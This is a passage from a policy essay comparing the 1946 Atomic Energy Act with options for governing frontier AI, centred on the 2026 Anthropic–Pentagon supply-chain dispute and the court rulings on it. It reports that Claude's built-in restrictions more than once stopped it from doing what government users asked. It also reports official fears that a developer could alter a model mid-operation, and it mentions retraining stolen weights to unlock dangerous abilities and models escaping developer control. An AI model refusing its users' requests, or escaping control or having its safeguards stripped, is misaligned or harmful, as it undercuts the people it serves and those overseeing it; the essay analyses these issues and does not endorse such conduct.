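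Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential. He refused the terms on 26 February, having already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

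The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Agencies obeyed within days, including the successors to both halves of the old Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which makes the country's nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders.

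Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying it, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said "we are very close here".

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers of information technology. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

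| | Section 3252, enacted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions count | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions to or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions to, extract data from or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
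| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Lin found that the government had little evidence of risk. In a four-page memorandum, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it could not access a model it had already delivered, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The government's remaining claim was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, based partly on the company's statements to the press.

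Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand and exceeded its authority under section 3252. She thought officials' conduct was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, since they had kept negotiating and agencies had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

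The appeals court in Washington, which alone reviews exclusions under the 2018 law, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. It had declined in April to suspend the designation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports. Writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He wrote that after the Maduro operation, the Pentagon could not be sure that Claude would perform as needed.

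The D.C. Circuit majority held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority took "manipulate" to mean roughly to arrange or control something skilfully, which a developer does whenever it trains a model. In response to evidence that Anthropic could not alter delivered copies, the majority said that the Pentagon would need new versions, which Anthropic would also train.

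Judge Karen Henderson dissented. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group, quotes parts of her dissent. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress had meant deceptive and deliberately subversive acts. In her view, the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and being called a threat.

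The text partly supports the majority, because the 2018 law says "any person" where the earlier law says "an adversary". But Henderson's reading fits the rest of the sentence better. If openly limiting a product counts as manipulating it, many ordinary software licences create a national security risk, and the secretary can choose which to act on.

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The rulings conflict over free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's timeline. It shows that the Pentagon hired Anthropic while the company was publicly calling for limits on AI, and acted against Anthropic only after the company refused the contract term. This is good evidence that the refusal caused the break.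 It does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work, but that order was not before the D.C. Circuit.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the court to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, supported the request, as did other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still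 open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

### Elected officials or the supplier

Hegseth publicly accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and wrote that the commander in chief and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The D.C. Circuit majority took a similar view, writing that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

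Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, explained why even two narrow limits might matter. Words such as "autonomous" and "defensive" have no settled meaning. If a contract allows autonomous systems only for defence, someone has to decide whether that covers protecting a ship during an attack, or a carrier group parked off a hostile coast. If the supplier decides, it is helping to make military policy.

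The senior official told Axios that negotiating with Anthropic over individual uses would be unworkable for the Pentagon. Michael stated in court papers that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any wider role in operations, but a commander could reasonably object even to having to make that call. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a reply from a think tank close to Trump, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty.

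Amodei claimed the right to withhold his company's product from two uses, choosing targets and surveillance, but did not dispute that the Pentagon makes military decisions. His argument about weapons is easier to defend. Anthropic has tested Claude and knows more than its customers about how it fails, so a warning that Claude is not ready to choose targets is the kind of judgement a manufacturer ought to make. His argument about surveillance is more political. He objected to practices that may be legal because, he argued, Congress should have restricted them and had not.

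But "lawful" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the executive makes the first judgement about what the law allows. Thompson, who sides with the Pentagon on the principle, acknowledges that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, has interpreted surveillance law aggressively. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the limits would have constrained it little except in doubtful cases, and the Pentagon was presumably contesting who would decide those cases.

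A company's refusal matters less if the government can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, and on the day of the ban OpenAI reached an agreement to work on classified networks. As long as rivals can do the same work, Anthropic can keep its own product out of a programme but cannot stop the programme. If one company were far ahead of the rest, its refusal would come much closer to the veto Hegseth described. The senior official admitted in February that other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work, so Claude would be hard to replace quickly.

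### Would any state tolerate it?

Thompson presents his own argument, which is about power, as blunter than Luckey's appeal to democracy. He starts from the claim that law matters only where someone can enforce it. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is as powerful as that comparison implies, Thompson reasons, a company that develops it and sets its own terms is building a base of power that could rival the American military, and no government would tolerate that. He concludes that Anthropic would have to accept a subordinate position and leave decisions about its models to Congress and the president, or the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei.

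He does not want Anthropic destroyed, and he concedes that current models are nowhere near rivalling the military. He thinks Hegseth's order to contractors went beyond the law. He would rather deal with AI surveillance through new laws and stronger oversight.

Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has long argued for more government oversight of AI, replies that Thompson slides from predicting what powerful states do to telling people to accept it. He also doubts that fear of private power explains the Pentagon's actions. A government with that fear would presumably address the whole industry and ask Congress for legislation. Instead, the government singled out Anthropic, which had worked closely with it, and by Wiblin's account then accepted from OpenAI the same conditions for ending a contract that it had found intolerable from Anthropic.

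Wiblin replies to Luckey that a company can decline to take part in something without governing the country. In a democracy, elected leaders must control the armed forces, but citizens and businesses need not supply whatever those leaders want. Wiblin accepts that the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to end the contract but objects to the punishment that followed. He also cites a YouGov poll for *The Economist* in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support company limits on military use as to oppose them. The poll weakens the claim that the public was on Hegseth's side, though it does not give Anthropic authority to act for the public.

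Wiblin has the better account of February 2026. Anthropic was not using Claude to threaten anyone, and it offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude. Thompson's argument is stronger as a forecast. His theory would predict the 1946 Act's ban on private atomic weapons, given the scale of the technology. The export controls of June 2026, which led Anthropic to disable two models, also fit his theory better than the dispute over contract terms does, because they targeted what the models could do.

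### Who controls the company?

Luckey and Thompson both object that nobody elected Amodei. Anthropic's filing of 26 October 2026 for a public sale of its shares shows who could overrule him. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), public shareholders will have almost no control:

- A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Its trustees may not directly hold stock in the company.
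- On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1 percent of the vote. The seven co-founders hold it through a company of their own.
- The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. Their control ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days.
- The trust's power has no end date, but the company can amend it.

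This structure would help Anthropic hold to a decision like the one in February. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), and ordinary shareholders might have demanded that it give in. But the structure would also protect a reckless decision by the founders. Anthropic's trustees, unlike the members of the Atomic Energy Commission, do not need Senate confirmation.

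Gibbons's comparison of AI company heads to a president with sole authority to launch nuclear weapons was mainly about their power to release a model. It overstates the formal power of Anthropic's chief executive, because a board can dismiss him, while a president needs nobody's agreement to order a launch. It also fits a refusal less well than a release. When Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, he withheld consent, much as a British officer with the second key could have prevented the launch of a Thor missile. Critics of sole authority, however, would give Congress, whose members answer to voters, the power to withhold consent.

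The White House announced its voluntary agreement with AI companies on 29 September, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling. Steinbock's objection that nobody can effectively enforce the agreement is serious, because it relies partly on supervision by the companies' own boards. At Anthropic, that would be a board chosen by the trust and the founders. The companies' promises also do not cover what the armed forces may do with a model.

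Under the ruling, the government can exclude a supplier whose restrictions are too tight without having to show bad motive, but the agreement gives it no means of acting against a company whose controls are too loose.

### What Congress had settled in 1946

In 1946, the question of whether a supplier could set conditions on the bomb did not arise, because the government owned everything it needed to make more bombs and would still have owned it if DuPont or Union Carbide had declined a contract. By contrast, Anthropic owns Claude's weights, and the Pentagon uses a copy on terms the two negotiated.

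Congress also decided by statute who would run the atomic programme, after public hearings, and gave the losing side a way to appeal to the president. Anthropic and the Pentagon had no such procedure. They argued by email and in the press until Hegseth turned to the procurement laws, and two courts then had to work out what Congress had meant by "subvert" and "manipulate". Hegseth notified Congress of the designation by letter. Section 3252 requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but Lin found that the letters did not describe any alternatives Hegseth had considered.

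The 1946 Act had no rule on how the armed forces could use atomic bombs, so the contrast is less complete on military use, which is what Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about.

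## Which parts of the 1946 design could be applied to AI?

The easiest part of the 1946 Act to reuse for frontier AI is the procedure that let the armed forces object to a civilian decision. The hardest is state ownership. Ranked by how much of their original job they could still do under present law, the seven main parts come out in this order:

1. Military liaison
2. A joint committee of Congress
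3. A civilian commission, but without job protection for its members
4. Control of the essential material, for which advanced chips are the nearest counterpart
5. Secrecy for research
6. Custody
7. Transfer of the property to the state, with compensation

Congress can create arrangements among officials, such as the commission, the committee and liaison, for any technology. Secrecy, custody, ownership and control of material apply to objects and information, so they work only if officials can tell which objects and information are dangerous and keep track of them.

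### Military liaison

The Military Liaison Committee itself decided which of the Commission's business was military, had a right to be told about all such business, and could raise objections with the president through the service secretaries. An AI version would be a standing committee of officers and defence officials, attached to whichever civilian body oversaw frontier models. It would be told early about restrictions on models that the forces use, and would state in writing which restrictions the forces could not accept.

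Under such a procedure, the Pentagon would have first raised its objection to Anthropic's terms with a civilian agency, and a secretary would then have had to agree to take it to the president. The result might have been the same, since President Trump himself ordered agencies to stop using Claude. But he would have heard a civilian agency's case as well as Hegseth's, and the courts would have had a record of both.

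This part requires no property and raises no constitutional problem, but it needs a civilian body to liaise with. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models, could fill that role until Congress created a larger body.

Its scope would be harder to settle. The 1946 Act covered everything the officers thought related to military applications, which was workable for bombs. The armed forces can use AI for translation, logistics and payroll as well as for choosing targets, so the same wording would let officers examine nearly everything a developer did. Congress would have to list the uses covered, such as targeting, surveillance and cyber operations.

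A proposal in a Senate bill, S. 2604, partly resembles the 1946 design. According to a summary on Congress Docket, the bill would require the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. (Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would lead the committee, and the services' vice chiefs would be members. The committee might give the forces an agreed position on AI, but its members would all be senior defence officials, so it would not bring the military's objections before any outside civilian authority.

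### A joint committee of Congress

Congress could create a joint committee on AI whenever it wanted, because it controls its own organisation. The obstacle is that many committees already handle part of the subject. In the last Congress, the House's bipartisan task force on AI drew its 24 members from 20 committees, according to a press release quoted by PYMNTS. The Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer’s Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), a one-page list for congressional staff, shows how finely Congress divides the work. One House Judiciary subcommittee handles AI along with the courts, intellectual property and the internet, while a Senate subcommittee handles it along with privacy, technology and the law.

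In 1946 few members of Congress had any stake in atomic energy, so giving one committee all the bills on it took little away from other committees. A joint committee with the same right to all AI bills would take bills on copyright, employment, policing and defence away from members who have spent years on those subjects.

One current proposal involves both chambers but is much weaker than the Joint Committee, which was permanent and controlled legislation. The Economy of the Future Commission Act has sponsors from both parties in the House and the Senate (MeriTalk, 2026). It would set up a commission to study AI's effects on work and education, the government's own use of AI, and American competitiveness. The commission would give Congress two reports, the first within seven months.

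A narrower joint committee would be more realistic. It could cover only the most capable models, their dangerous abilities and the government's use of them, and leave the rest of AI to the existing committees. It would need the right to be "fully and currently informed", but not sole control of bills. That right was effective in 1946 because one agency had nearly all the information. Today the companies have it, so Congress would have to make them report to an agency, or the committee would have to use subpoenas, as the 1946 Act allowed the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to do.

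Congress would also want to keep the new committee from becoming a promoter of what it oversaw, as the Joint Committee did. Term limits might help, but members would then have less of the expertise that made the Joint Committee so hard for officials to mislead.

### A commission whose members the president can dismiss

The 1946 Act let the president dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, a rule the Supreme Court had upheld in 1935. The Court reversed that position by six votes to three on 29 June 2026.

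The case began in March 2025, when President Trump fired the Federal Trade Commission's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of any of the three faults. Slaughter sued. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, the president. Because officers who use that power act on the president's behalf, Roberts argued, the president must be able to remove them, and voters can then hold him responsible for what they do. The Court overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision.

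Justice Sonia Sotomayor objects in her dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal and that independent commissions date back to 1887. She also predicts chaos, because the majority left so many other offices in doubt.

Congress could almost certainly no longer protect the members of an AI commission from being fired without cause if the commission had powers like those of 1946. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Supreme Court treats an agency as using executive power whenever it carries out a law against private parties, including by writing binding rules, deciding cases or suing in federal court. The Atomic Energy Commission issued licences, inspected contractors and could ask a court to stop anyone about to break the Act. It also made weapons on the president's orders.

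The Court has recognised one exception, in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. It upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls that ruling narrow. A new AI commission would have no such tradition to cite.

The opinion also allows for offices that have no executive power. The members of a body that only tested models, investigated accidents and published its findings might therefore still be protected from removal, though no court has said so. Such a body would resemble the General Advisory Committee more than the Commission.

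Presidential practice had already moved this way. The law on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *42 USC 5841*, repeats the 1946 removal clause word for word. In June 2025 Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the commission, learned by email that his position was "terminated effective immediately". He was the first member a president had fired since the agency began work in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. A White House spokeswoman explained the firing by saying that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction", according to NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025).

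This loss matters more for dissent than for decisions about weapons, where the president always had the last word. Three commissioners told Truman in 1949 that they opposed the hydrogen bomb, and Henry Smyth voted alone in 1954 to restore Oppenheimer's clearance. Neither act gave the president a lawful reason to dismiss a commissioner. Commissioners whom the president can dismiss at will are likely to dissent less often.

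The majority has a fair point against independence too. Roberts quotes an earlier opinion saying that freeing an agency from the president often brings only "increased subservience to congressional direction", which describes the Atomic Energy Commission under John McCone fairly well.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require a quorum or a supermajority vote for a commission to act. Suppose an AI commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needed four votes to act. The president could still fire both members from the other party, but the commission could not act until the Senate confirmed a replacement.

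The rule would restrain a president only if companies needed a licence before releasing a model. A commission that could not act would then hold up releases, which would give the president a reason to keep its seats full. If companies were free to release models until the commission objected, a president who disliked regulation could end it by firing two commissioners.

Congress would have to pass a new law in any event. *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study by the AI policy researchers Mark and Scher (2025), explains that courts now expect Congress to clearly authorise an agency before it decides a question of great economic or political importance. The study concludes that no existing agency has the authority to license frontier models.

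Mark and Scher also worry about speed. A major rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days or more in public comment, and another 90 days in a final review. Approval to collect the same information from ten or more companies can take over 200 days. A developer could release several models in that time, so they want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of this process. But the Congressional Research Service lists procedural rules among the few remaining limits on a president's influence over commissions. The exemptions would make the regulator faster but harder for outsiders to slow down, and the ability to slow it down has become more valuable since *Slaughter*.

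### Chips as the counterpart of fissionable material

The 1946 system rested on the government's monopoly of fissionable material, because nobody can make a bomb without that material. Several of the studies Hatz reviewed consider advanced chips as a possible equivalent. One of these, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme), proposes that participating countries regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and together restrict the supply of essential inputs to countries that stay out.

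Chips are suited to government control in that few companies can make the best ones and a data centre full of them is hard to hide. But plutonium had hardly any civilian buyers in 1946, while the chips that train a frontier model can also be used to forecast the weather, search for drugs or run a company's customer service. A government that owned them all would be allocating equipment to much of the economy.

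A monopoly would also become less effective over time. Mark and Scher cite research suggesting that better algorithms will let people develop capable models on less specialised hardware. Any fixed limit on computing power would then miss a growing share of dangerous models.

The Act's lighter rules for uranium ore, which left deposits in private hands but required licences for transfers, suit chips much better. The Act also let the Commission demand reports on who held ore and where they shipped it, but exempted small quantities. Similar rules for chips would require licences for large transfers and a register of large data centres, but would exempt a laboratory that buys a dozen chips. Officials would know who was able to train a frontier model without the government owning the hardware.

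Two other provisions could be applied to AI. The Commission had a duty to distribute enough fissionable material for widespread independent research, and the counterpart would be publicly funded computing time for universities. The Commission also had to recall material from anyone who ignored its safety standards. That would be easier with rented computing power than it was with plutonium, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer remotely.

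Officials could not tell from any of this which large users are dangerous. The 1946 Act counted a component as part of a plutonium or uranium plant if someone had "especially designed" it for that purpose, and few such parts had another use. Many advanced chips are especially designed for AI, but officials can't tell from the chips whether the AI will plan an attack or read X-rays. They could use a register to decide where to ask questions, but they would have to examine the models to get the answers.

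### Restricted Data and AI research

Atomic secrecy law already applies to AI in one respect. Two researchers writing for Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, argue that a model that explained how to build an atomic bomb could be communicating Restricted Data, even if it had learned everything from public documents.

The argument for applying the 1946 secrecy rule to AI relies on a 1979 case. Howard Morland, a writer for the magazine *The Progressive*, worked out the design principle of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and published sources. A federal judge blocked his article after the government argued that it was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had published together before. The case is a weak precedent because the government dropped it after a newspaper printed similar material, and no higher court has ever ruled on whether the secrecy rule is constitutional.

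Under this reading, a company's legal position depends on whether it publishes its weights. If it keeps them private, it can filter what the model produces, and perhaps only a forbidden answer would count as Restricted Data. If it publishes weights from which users can extract bomb designs, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data, and the company could not take them back.

The Princeton researchers think a developer's public warnings about nuclear risk could help prove it had "reason to believe" the information would do harm, which is enough for a conviction. If so, the law would discourage the companies that know most about the danger from discussing it.

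Developers need a safe way to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold. The *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (AIP, 2026), or ATOMIC Act, may provide one. The bill reached the House on 27 July and would have the National Nuclear Security Administration set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. The largest companies can probably arrange such tests informally, but smaller ones may have no one to ask.

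However, existing law covers only nuclear information, not instructions for a biological weapon or the methods developers use to make models more capable. Congress would need to create a new category of secret to classify those methods. Mark and Scher favour the idea but expect it to raise First Amendment problems.

Their argument has three steps:

- **Research is speech.** The First Amendment protects academic work, and probably also the algorithms that engineers write, read and discuss. In a case about an encryption program called Snuffle, a federal appeals court protected the readable source code but not the machine instructions that a computer makes from it. Model weights resemble the machine instructions, so they probably have no protection.
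- **Classification would stop speech in advance.** Courts presume that such a "prior restraint" is unconstitutional. Under the Supreme Court's 1971 decision on the Pentagon Papers, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.
- **The evidence for AI is weaker.** When the government went to court over the hydrogen bomb article, everyone knew what a nuclear weapon could do. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and no precedent accepts a speculative risk as sufficient.

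The 1946 Act put both the bomb and the knowledge of how to make it under state control. For AI, a court today would probably let the government restrict a finished model but not a paper about how to train one.

Enforcement would also be difficult. Prosecuting someone for a leak may mean exposing more secrets at trial, so agencies often prefer to deal with leaks quietly. Someone who read a secret paper on bomb design in 1950 still needed plutonium to build one, but someone who reads about a better training method can sometimes try it on a personal computer.

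Secrecy would do harm even if it worked. Zaidi and Dafoe, in a study that Hatz reviews, argue that it can badly damage discussion inside an organisation and the trust that countries need to cooperate. The advisers' report on the hydrogen bomb supports their argument, since it stayed secret until 1974, long after it could have informed any public debate. Classification might be justified for a few AI findings that would plainly help someone cause mass casualties. Classifying AI research in general would probably fail in court, and do harm if it survived.

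### Custody

Custody of a model gives the owner much less control than custody of a bomb. The Commission had 13 bombs in 1947, and the theft of one would have left it with 12. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, and the owner may never find out how many copies exist.

The developer also keeps the ability to change the model. Los Alamos wanted access to the stored bombs to improve them, but an AI company can give the Pentagon a copy of its model and keep improving its own, so officials would hold one version while the company developed the next.

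A technical lock would help less with AI than it did with bombs. Hatz mentions a proposal for "Permissive Action Links for AI", named after the coded locks that Kennedy ordered for nuclear weapons. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests restrains someone who can only send it questions. But Mark and Scher note the risk that once a developer has released the weights, people will train the model further to bring out dangerous abilities. A thief with skilled staff could do the same with stolen weights. The bomb's lock was harder to remove because it was part of a device that few people could take apart and rebuild.

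Guarding is the only part of custody that could be applied to AI. The government could require developers to keep the weights of their most capable models in secure data centres, record who has access to them, submit to inspection and report thefts. Soldiers guarded the Commission's storage sites in much the same way in 1950. These measures would make a theft less likely but could not undo one. After a theft, the government's best remaining control would be over chips, because the thief would need many of them to run the model on a large scale.

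### What the property would cost

The 1947 transfer cost the Treasury nothing. A similar transfer of frontier AI would require a purchase, and a rough calculation shows its scale.

The Manhattan Project's plants cost about $1.4 billion, or about $25 billion in today's money, since prices have risen roughly eighteenfold since the middle of the war. Private investors put more than $100 billion into AI in 2024, according to figures that Mark and Scher cite, which is about four times what the plants cost. Compensation would depend on the companies' current value, which changes from month to month. If the leading developers were worth $1 trillion together, a figure assumed for easy arithmetic, the government would owe about forty times the cost of the plants in today's money.

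The $1.4 billion is what the government spent on the plants, whereas a company's market value includes the profits investors expect. Those expected profits are why the bill would be so high, since an owner whose property the state takes is entitled to the market price.

The 1946 Act's procedure would not make this much easier. It gave owners half of a disputed price at once, so on the same assumption the government would pay $500 billion before the lawsuits began. When the Commission priced a patent, it could consider how much of the research federal money had paid for, but that would reduce the bill very little for companies that raised their money from investors.

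The government might also lose much of what it paid for in the purchase. In 1947 the Commission took over the contracts under which DuPont's successors and the universities supplied staff, who could not find similar work with any private employer. AI researchers could leave for another company, perhaps a foreign one, and take their knowledge with them.

### The general-purpose objection

Critics of the nuclear analogy, several of whom Hatz cites, say that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI is useful almost everywhere. On this view, a joint committee on AI makes no more sense than one on electricity.

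Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. This is a good defence of studying the 1946 precedent, but it does not help someone who wants to borrow a provision from the Act, because the provision has to work on AI.

Controls on chips, research and weights face a strong objection, because the same chip, paper or model can serve a hospital or a weapons programme, and officials cannot restrict one use without affecting the other. The objection is much weaker against arrangements among officials. A hospital can go on using AI while the Pentagon puts its complaints in writing or a committee of Congress questions the people who test new models. Military liaison and the congressional committee therefore rank first. The commission comes next, since it could start with testing and reporting before it licensed anything.

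Because AI is a general-purpose technology, the limits of these bodies' jurisdiction are harder to define. A threshold based on the amount of computing used to train a model, like the one in the ATOMIC Act, would exclude ordinary software. It would be a crude test, and Congress would have to revise it often.

The objection also depends on the false assumption that legislators in 1946 thought atomic energy was a narrow technology. Congress imposed the monopoly even though it expected atomic energy to transform the economy. It predicted in the Act that atomic energy would cause "profound changes in our present way of life", and it required the Commission to give it an estimate of the social, political, economic and international effects of any civilian use before licensing that use.

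The 90-day wait for a licence delayed almost no company in 1946, because hardly anyone was using atomic energy yet and few companies were ready to apply. The same rule for AI would interrupt products that people already use at work every day.

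## Should the state own frontier AI, license it or leave it private?

Congress chose public ownership of atomic energy in 1946 and allowed licensed private reactors in 1954. By late 2026, some writers supported each approach for frontier AI. Others wanted to leave the companies alone, or to divide control among enough bodies that none could exercise it alone.

### Public ownership

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, argues bluntly for state ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and says a handful of oligarchs should not control it. Much of his evidence comes from inside the industry. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and Jacob Coxon resigned from the company because he thought it and OpenAI were "gambling with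 our lives". Many people suspect that such warnings are advertising. Ackerman replies that outsiders cannot see into the laboratories, so they cannot tell whether the owners are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud.

Some readers took Ackerman's original proposal for a bailout, perhaps because they remembered how much France paid the owners when it nationalised industries in the 1980s. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), published three days later, replied that the owners of AI companies "should get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it". Ackerman calls this a question of sovereignty and proposes using the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use against Anthropic. But that law covers what a company supplies and doesn't extend to its ownership, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing the steel mills without authority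 from Congress.

Ackerman shares the premise Congress adopted in 1946, when it made private possession of an atomic bomb a crime. He also objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in what he calls the "Security State", but the atomic precedent counts against him there, because the publicly owned industry produced what the armed forces asked for, and within thirteen years the military held most of the weapons.

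In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 people in the Pentagon and Congress would be asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He expected the government to go ahead with one. The question did come up, and even Sam Altman has said that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. But at the end of 2026 private companies were still building the leading models, and the government was negotiating with them over access.

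Politicians on both the left and right are interested in a milder version of public ownership. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders asks whether a few billionaires should determine the future of humanity. Under his plan, AI companies would transfer half their stock to a government-run investment fund, as Schena (2026) explains in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that President Trump has hinted that he likes the idea of public stakes, while his former AI adviser David Sacks called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax".

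The Sanders plan is partly about who receives the profits, a question that hardly concerned Congress in 1946. A fund that held half the shares but didn't intervene in management would do little about a dangerous model. If the fund voted its shares, officials would be helping to decide what the companies release, and the dispute would be about control, as it was in 1946.

### Private companies under federal supervision

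People who want companies to keep ownership of frontier AI but answer to a regulator can cite the 1954 Act, which The National Interest recommended in 2025 as a model for AI. On this view, the Act shows that a government can give up ownership of a dangerous technology and keep the power to refuse permission. A utility needed the Commission's approval before it built a reactor and again before it ran one.

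The main frontier AI bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, borrows less from the 1954 Act than its use of the word "licence" suggests, because it would license auditors, whereas the 1954 Act licensed reactors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July. They drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes its main provisions. The bill would use the same training threshold as the ATOMIC Act, though officials could change it by rule. Large developers would have to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and report safety incidents. The very largest would also have to hire outside auditors licensed by an under secretary of commerce.

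House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any that do not pass before this Congress ends in January will lapse.

Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own draft, which Politico published on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explain how the government could block a model under it:

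- Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to petition a federal court.
- It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The judge would decide without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

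Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that Anthropic's draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft also reverses the burden of proof from 1954, when the company had to satisfy the regulator. The FRONTIER Act would override many of the same state laws on frontier AI. But Hashim notes that, unlike Anthropic's draft, it is not written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

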